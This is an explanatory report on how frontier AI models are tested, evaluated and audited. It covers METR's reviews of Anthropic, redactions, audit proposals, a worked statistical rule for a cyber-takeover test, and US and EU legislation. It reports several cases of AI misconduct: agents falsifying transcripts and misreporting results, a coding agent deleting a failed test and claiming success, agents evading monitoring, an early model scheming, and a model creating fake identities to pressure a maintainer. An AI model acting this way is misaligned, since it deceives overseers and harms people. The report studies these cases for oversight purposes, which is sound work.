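Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise the type of test. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing information about specific tests, training environments and monitoring from the training data of potentially dangerous models. The case is so far mostly conceptual. An agent with web access could also look up much of what its developer had removed.

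Reviewers can catch many kinds of cheating by reading transcripts, but they have to compare what a model did with what it reported. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of cheating, the flagged runs at first looked like grading errors, but the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. The falsified transcripts from July are a reason to keep a second record that agents can't access.

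Interpretability checks can detect that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. But they need access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. A probe that works on known examples may also fail on a new model or in a different situation.

### Monitoring real use

Monitoring a released model avoids the problem of artificial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions included a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% included a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the set.

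The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ for other users. Monitoring can also miss bad behaviour that an agent hides well. Because monitoring finds problems only after they occur, it can't replace testing before release for harms as severe as those in the state laws.

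## What do outside evaluators and auditors add?

Outside evaluators can find errors that a developer missed or had reason to overlook. In November 2026, METR showed that Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research had left out important doubts. But developers decide which outsiders get access, what they see and often how much evidence they can publish, so readers of an outside report may have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's.

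### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An outsider can test a model, review a developer's evidence, or audit whether the developer followed its own rules. Each job catches different mistakes.

Outside testing can reveal behaviour that the developer did not look for or had underestimated. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and attributed the problem largely to a flaw it had since fixed. Customers never used the version Apollo tested. Testing a model shows little about what happens inside the company, such as whether staff ignored a warning.

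A reviewer checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, faults it could find without running a new test.

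Reviewers depend mostly on records the developer gives them. The February report drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised. This can expose a skipped test or a manager who overrode a rule, but a company that promised only an easy test can pass the audit. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026.

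Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that many of the companies' claims may be too vague to audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test before release, but there is no settled method for checking a claim that the risk of losing control of a model is low. Cotra thinks outsiders should for now put less effort into verifying such claims and more into producing their own evidence.

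### How much access evaluators get

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary, even between one evaluator and one company.

| METR's work | Time | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days with the model | The model, its visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text |
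| Evaluation of Mythos 5.2 | Observations dated 23 September | The model, a questionnaire and an interview | The same |
| Assessment of research acceleration | 12 August to 29 October | Internal records and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything that was not public |
| Embedded team of six | From October | Internal tools, on company equipment | Can require the removal of certain sensitive findings |

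METR (2026) based its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including the benchmark scores. It added a few tests of its own, such as a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is less independent testing than the word "evaluation" can suggest. If Anthropic had made a mistake in one of the 212 scores, METR would have had little chance of finding it in ten days.

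The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was also out of date when it was published. METR's summary appeared on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, but its observations were almost seven weeks old. They concerned a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR judged that version substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. By November METR had learned far more from Anthropic's internal records, and it referred readers to its newer report.

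METR took no payment for either evaluation. It is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from AI companies, though they give it access to models and free tokens (credits for running the models), according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

METR has also tried to defeat companies' internal monitoring. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and another at OpenAI, published in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators can't confirm such fixes if their access ends with the report.

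The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need money from developers or donors, but it relies on developers to give it unreleased models voluntarily. In late 2024, it and the American institute that became CAISI tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published joint reports.

Outside tests can also create risks. In one of the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. An outside evaluator therefore needs containment as strong as a developer's.

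Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was in early talks with Hugging Face.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators spent 11 weeks on the study, or roughly half a year of one person's time.

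According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's unreleased models from information such as training records, benchmark scores and staff numbers. It did not ask to try the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. To include models that Anthropic never sold, it used the date each became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had earlier estimated the new rate at about 1.7 times the old one, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

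The 95% confidence interval for METR's figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and using models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

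METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that share would mean AI alone produced a 1.8-fold acceleration, just under Anthropic's twofold threshold. If the pace tripled, it would mean a 2.6-fold acceleration. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the evidence to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's figures are compatible with that view but do not establish it.

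### What the August report left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the company was less sure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

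METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible as a best guess, and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But readers would not have known that the company's estimate was so close to its threshold, or that the company thought it might already have crossed that threshold.

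METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it faulted how the report described the acceleration from automated R&D.

Testing the released models could not have uncovered this, because the evidence was in a document. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had been giving it private drafts for about a year, beginning with the one described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The public still waited almost three months for the correction.

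### What can a reader check?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR disclosed that the redactions covered most of the evidence it found most informative.

| Readers can check | Readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|
| The range of estimates from benchmark scores | Key measurements from earlier stages of development |
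| How the estimate changes with other methods of analysis | Estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving |
| METR's stated reasons why it could be wrong | Details of what might slow progress down |
| What kinds of evidence Anthropic removed | Forecasts for future models |

Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up other AI developers. That is a serious safety reason, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help others speed up their own. But a company would also remove such details to protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

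The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same records, and readers cannot check whether they would have agreed with METR's.

An evaluator's public reports don't always depend this much on hidden evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers decide how much to rely on a report, so any outside evaluation with redactions should include one.

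Besides redacting reports, a company can limit what the public learns by withdrawing questions during an assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a company that can do this can avoid an embarrassing answer without having to redact it.

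Congress could get around some of these limits by subpoenaing Anthropic, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. A subpoena could let lawmakers see the full report without publishing it.

### Proposals for better audits

When a company says it has had an "independent audit," readers learn little about how thorough the audit was. To address this, Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should give the right answer even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let a customer or an official compare two audits without reading every document behind them.

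METR's acceleration assessment would probably belong near the lower end of this scale. METR had unusually rich access, but the records came from Anthropic, which could refuse requests, and METR had little means of detecting false or missing records. An auditor at the highest level would need to confirm the data independently, for example by taking readings directly from the company's computers. That would be much more intrusive, and nobody has yet shown that it would work at a leading AI company.

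Brundage and colleagues also examine the risks of letting the audited company pay its auditor. The Illinois law follows this model, although it bars payment that depends on the findings. An auditor can still lose next year's contract by being strict. A common fund, financed by all developers and run by someone else, would weaken the incentive to be lenient.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, because better levels of assurance alone would not let outsiders judge it. With the evidence public, companies could copy each other's safety methods, scientists with no stake in the industry could contribute, and everyone could see which evaluators did careful work. If evaluators publish only verdicts, companies can more easily choose a lenient evaluator.

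Cotra thought METR came fairly close to this standard in its report on the Hugging Face attack, which included an appendix on its methods. She wrote that a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment, which METR published six weeks after her essay, falls well short of the standard because so much of the evidence is missing.

Most outside researchers have no agreement with a developer, and one who finds a jailbreak may lose their account or face a legal threat for breaking the terms of service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes: standard reports for flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith testing, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. Researchers without agreements can try many approaches that a small contracted team would not think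 of, but legal protection would not give them access to unreleased models or internal records.

### Can an evaluator be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors, the whole organisation would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

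METR disclosed another conflict of interest in its November assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which is a reasonable precaution, though taking the person off the project would have been stricter.

Money is a smaller concern than access. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose free tokens from one company, but it could not easily replace the access. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again, and donations would not remove that risk.

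METR's record is the best evidence against the concern that outside evaluators mainly want to please the companies they review. It has told Anthropic that one report did not support its own conclusion and that another gave readers the wrong impression of how fast research was moving. But outsiders don't see the drafts, so they can't tell whether METR has softened other findings.

The new embedded team again raises the question of independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but the six METR staff work in its offices and on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such teams to the government supervisors who work inside banks. An important difference is that Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank cannot remove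 its supervisors.

### Who could do the work?

If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted an embedded team of six, the size of METR's, they would need a total of 36 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer. The companies themselves want to hire such people. One member of the writing group for the Carnegie Endowment's November report on verifying developers' claims has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser to the report has joined OpenAI, according to the affiliations that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list.

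Large consulting firms could supply more staff, but they may know less about how AI tests go wrong. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would ease the staff shortage, because a second team could check a result without starting from scratch.

Developers have reason to worry about security as well. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR also says its confidentiality policy restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Evaluators can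 reduce the danger further by working on a company's own equipment, but this makes them more dependent on the company.

The largest developers seem able to afford the work itself, since a team like the one that assessed Anthropic's research is tiny compared with the company's own staff. Delay may be a bigger burden, particularly if a developer has to hold back a model while an outsider finishes testing it. A small developer would find an 11-week investigation much harder to support.

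Federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, could address several of these objections. The Federation of American Scientists wants such centres to assess the standards behind the government's classified hacking benchmark. It notes that their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and buildings. As with cloud services, outside assessors would do the checking and federal officials would decide.

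This would help more with security and commercial conflicts than with the shortage of experts, since the centres would compete for many of the same people. It would also do little to improve public scrutiny, because the benchmark and much of the evidence would stay secret. The proposal covers tests of hacking ability under a federal order, so it would not have given anyone the right to read the private version of Anthropic's August report.

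## What would a rigorous testing regime have to require?

A rigorous regime would make a developer state, before it tests a model, what it wants to show and what result would count as failure. The developer would then have to test hard enough to find a problem if there is one, let others check the work, and act on a bad result. No American law requires all of this. Three federal proposals would come closer, and the draft SAFE AI Act would come closest.

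Each requirement below responds to a weakness in current testing. "Inspector" means whoever checks the evidence, whether a government examiner or a private firm.

### Before the test

Developers can decide what a result means after they have seen it. Anthropic, for example, set aside a persuasion score that had reached its threshold. A regime should require developers to write down the claim they are testing and the threshold before the first run. An inspector would want a dated copy filed with an outside body and a log of every later change.

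Someone also has to choose the threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies set hazard levels for AI, with safeguards for each level, much as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Companies could then no longer set different thresholds for the same ability. The agencies would first need tests that reliably determine a model's hazard level, and these are harder to develop than the levels themselves.

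Developers should also have to justify their list of risks. Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted the July attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents. An inspector would ask for a register of every risk the developer considered, its reasons for leaving any out, and proof that outsiders could add to the register. The inspector could quickly check the register for gaps by looking for serious recent incidents, at any company, that match nothing in it.

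Those agents were running inside OpenAI, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late. Developers should test a model before their own staff use it widely. Testing also involves using the model, so the first tests should take place in strict containment. An inspector could compare the dates of the results with access logs showing when employees first used the model.

### During the test

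A developer should have to show that it tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. Improving only the software around a model, called its scaffold, can greatly raise its score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Useful evidence would include a chart of the model's score against the computing budget. If doubling the budget adds almost nothing, and a second team with its own scaffold does no better, the result is probably close to what current methods can achieve. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the tester stopped too early to find that limit.

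Every score also needs a margin of error. Inspectors should get the result of each task, not just the average, so they can recalculate the margin and check whether the tester counted closely related tasks as independent.

To check for gaming, an inspector would need a record of the run that the agents could not alter, because some agents falsified their transcripts in the July attack. People should read a sample of both successful and failed runs. The developer should also rerun some tasks after changing what the model believes about the test. When testing for dangerous abilities, the developer should briefly fine-tune the model to check for sandbagging.

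### After the test

A second team should repeat at least a random sample of the tasks with its own software. This could catch setup errors like the one in OpenAI's HealthBench test. An inspector would compare the two sets of results and ask about any gap too large to be due to chance.

The developer should not choose that second team. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, since CAISI and its British counterpart also test some models. But the proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, which could make it harder for companies to choose a lenient one.

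Developers also keep changing their models, so a result can be out of date by the time of release, as METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 were. An inspector can compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a model's weights, to check whether a company tested the version it sells. The rules should list the changes that trigger a new test, including further training, new tools and weaker filters. The FDA's advance plans for changes to medical software are a possible template.

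After release, a developer needs to know how much misuse its monitoring misses. It can plant known cases and count how many the monitoring catches. If the monitoring catches 80 of 100 planted cases and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real cases in total (40/0.8). Real attackers may hide better than testers do, so 50 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Finally, a failed test must have a consequence, and New York City's hiring law doesn't set one. A better rule would name the action that follows a failed test, the person who must take it and the deadline. An inspector would check what the company did about its past failures. If none are on record, the company may have excellent models, or its tests may be easy.

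### From "assess cyber risk" to a testable rule

If a law told developers only to "assess cyber risk", a company might comply by writing a two-page memo. The table shows how a regulator could make the duty specific. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without safeguards or human help, the model can take over fewer than 20% of simulated networks like those of a mid-sized hospital |
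| Test plan | The model gets the best available tools, ten runs and $5,000 of computing per network; one successful run counts as a takeover |
| Sample size | 100 networks, designed separately and never shown to the developer |
| Margin | 8 percentage points for better tools that others may build |
| Decision rule | The model passes if the 95% upper bound on its takeover rate is below 12% |
| Consequence | After a failure, only named staff may use the model until an outside team confirms that added safeguards work |

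The 12% is the threshold minus the margin. The pass mark has to be lower still because of sampling error. A model with a true takeover rate of 12% would take control of six or fewer of the 100 networks about 3.7% of the time, and seven or fewer about 7.6% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly passing such a model below 5%, the regulator has to set the pass mark at six takeovers.

A model with a true takeover rate of 3% would pass about 97% of the time. A model with a 5% rate would pass about 77% of the time, so a developer with a fairly safe model might fail through bad luck. The developer could reduce that risk by paying for more networks. With only 30 networks, a single takeover would mean failure, and the model with the 5% rate would fail about 79% of the time.

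Because the developer has to prove its claim, this rule gives it a reason to run a larger test. If a regulator could instead act only after a test proved that the rate was above 20%, the developer would benefit from a small test. With ten networks, even four takeovers would not be enough proof at the same level of confidence, so the model would pass.

The developer must also report every attempt at the test. If a model with a true rate of 12% took the whole test ten times, with new networks each time, it would have about a 31% chance of passing at least once.

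Someone has to set the 20% threshold by judging how success on simulated networks relates to damage at a real hospital, because statistics can't determine it. They should publish their reasoning so that critics can challenge it. Some current models would probably fail the test anyway, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI would have to argue that safeguards and limits on access keep the model's hacking ability away from criminals, and no single test can show that.

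### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The author starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

For the hacking example, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not make a successful attack on a hospital materially more likely. The developer could support it with three smaller claims, offering jailbreak tests as evidence that filters stop most requests for help with an attack, planted cases as evidence that monitoring catches most people who get past the filters, and attempted break-ins as evidence that thieves can't steal the weights. An inspector could then see which claim had weak evidence, which is hard to do with a 200-page system card.

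An argument that a model is safe can understate the risk if it wrongly assumes that safeguards fail independently. If a filter and a monitoring system each miss 10% of all attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same trick defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%. An argument that depends on many claims can also be weak even when each claim is likely. If it needs eight independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%.

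The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company that has released many models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption.

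A regulator can counter this bias by having a separate team write the strongest case against release. It can also require the developer to list in advance the findings that would invalidate its argument, such as a public jailbreak that works on most requests.

### The federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, was the forerunner of the current proposals. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it in June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Independent companies would have audited developers under CAISI's supervision, according to LawAI. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's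 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

In July the same sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. In November Trahan released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally supported so far. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer followed with an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

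*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organisations |
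| When | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months (July text) | Before internal or external deployment | Before release |
| By whose standard | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government | Licensing rules under a new regulator |
| How the government can block a model | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary (July text) | Order from the Commerce Secretary | By withholding the approval a model needs for release |

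The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would license private verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. It could see a developer's unredacted records and would have to cover risks from internal use. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to soften the findings.

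An organisation loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This rule gives it a better incentive than an ordinary audit contract does. But disasters are rare, so a lenient organisation might keep its licence for years.

The weakest part of the July text is its standard for acceptable protection. Protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of each. Under a literal reading, a model with $10 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 50% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $500 million. Two honest verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The department could narrow the standard in its regulations by requiring specific claims,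 margins of error and evidence of elicitation.

The July text also leaves gaps in coverage. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a verification organisation. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but had only $2 billion in revenue would be exempt. The department may raise these thresholds and the one for computing power, but it may not lower them. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, the department could not extend the rules to cover it.

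The July sponsors had wanted a uniform national standard. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version instead makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed, and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself.

The SAFE AI Act meets more of the requirements than the others. It covers internal use, stops developers from choosing the standard or the tester, and sets a consequence for failure. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and for independent evaluation before internal and external deployment. The draft comes close to that request, but its value depends on standards that nobody has written yet, and a standard that said only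 "assess cyber risk" would waste the new powers.

A rigorous testing regime also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing an earlier blueprint, warns that a testing requirement will be weak if CAISI can't keep pace with releases. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testers would be independent of the companies but not of the White House.

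The MONITOR Act has the firmest consequence for failing a test, because a developer needs approval before release. If a model took over seven of the 100 networks in the hacking test, one more than the pass mark allows, a licensing law like this would require the developer to produce better evidence or wait. If the government had only an emergency power, the model would go on sale unless an official could show that it was dangerous enough to stop, and seven takeovers in a simulation would hardly prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

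Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department met no such test when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wants compulsory evaluations before deployment, which is more than Anthropic's draft seems to offer.

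A testing regime would take time to set up. The SAFE draft gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its duties start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the department has 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers must hire a verification organisation within a year of the department licensing the first one with room for clients. If Congress passed that text in March 2027 and the department issued that first licence in December 2027, the duty to hire would begin in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for the MONITOR Act.

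None of the three is close to becoming law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a separate bill with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bill it has not passed will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

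### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

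A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Its safety chapter covers much of the list above. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, with safety margins, and try to draw out as much of a model's capability as realistic attackers could. They also guard against models that underperform on purpose. They use outside evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

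The EU requires testing but sets no common pass mark. European developers propose their own risk levels and decide what counts as acceptable, subject to the Commission's review. The SAFE AI Act would go further than the EU's rules if the American regulator put thresholds in its standards.

### The case against detailed rules

Nobody yet knows which test scores predict a catastrophe, which is a good reason to be wary of detailed rules. A threshold such as 20% of simulated networks could make a guess look precise, and companies might concentrate on that one test and neglect dangers it doesn't cover. But a law can require companies to state their claims before testing, report a margin of error and include a second team's results, all without naming a benchmark or a score. The immature science also weakens companies' own assurances, because they can't show that a danger is small without a way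 to measure it.

Rules can also go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place "won't work". He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The July text follows this approach by requiring verifiers to keep their methods current or lose their licences. It also requires the department to review its rules for developers' frameworks every year. Even a yearly review is slow in this field, given that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped in less than a month. A regulator would do better to specify the kind of evidence it wants and let testers update the tasks.

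Large developers can probably afford the tests. Computing for the hacking test would cost at most $500,000, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, though building 100 realistic networks would add to that. Time is a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, and an eight-week laboratory trial would have taken 56 of those days. One answer is to run long trials on a fixed schedule and quicker tests in between, with a new long trial whenever the quicker tests show a large enough gain in ability.

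If a regulator publishes its test tasks, attackers may learn from them and developers can train on them, but if it keeps them secret, outsiders can't check them for errors. A workable compromise is to publish the rules, the number of tasks and some retired examples, and let a second team with security clearance inspect the remaining tasks.

Detailed rules may also protect the largest companies from competition, since they already have testing staff and lawyers. OpenAI's request for compulsory testing therefore deserves some suspicion, though a self-interested motive wouldn't make the proposal wrong. The FRONTIER Act's high financial thresholds would spare smaller firms, but a small firm can build a dangerous model. A fairer approach would base the duty to test on what a model can do and have the government provide shared test networks and evaluators. Smaller developers could then meet the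 same standard without building their own testing departments, although the public would have to pay for part of the testing.
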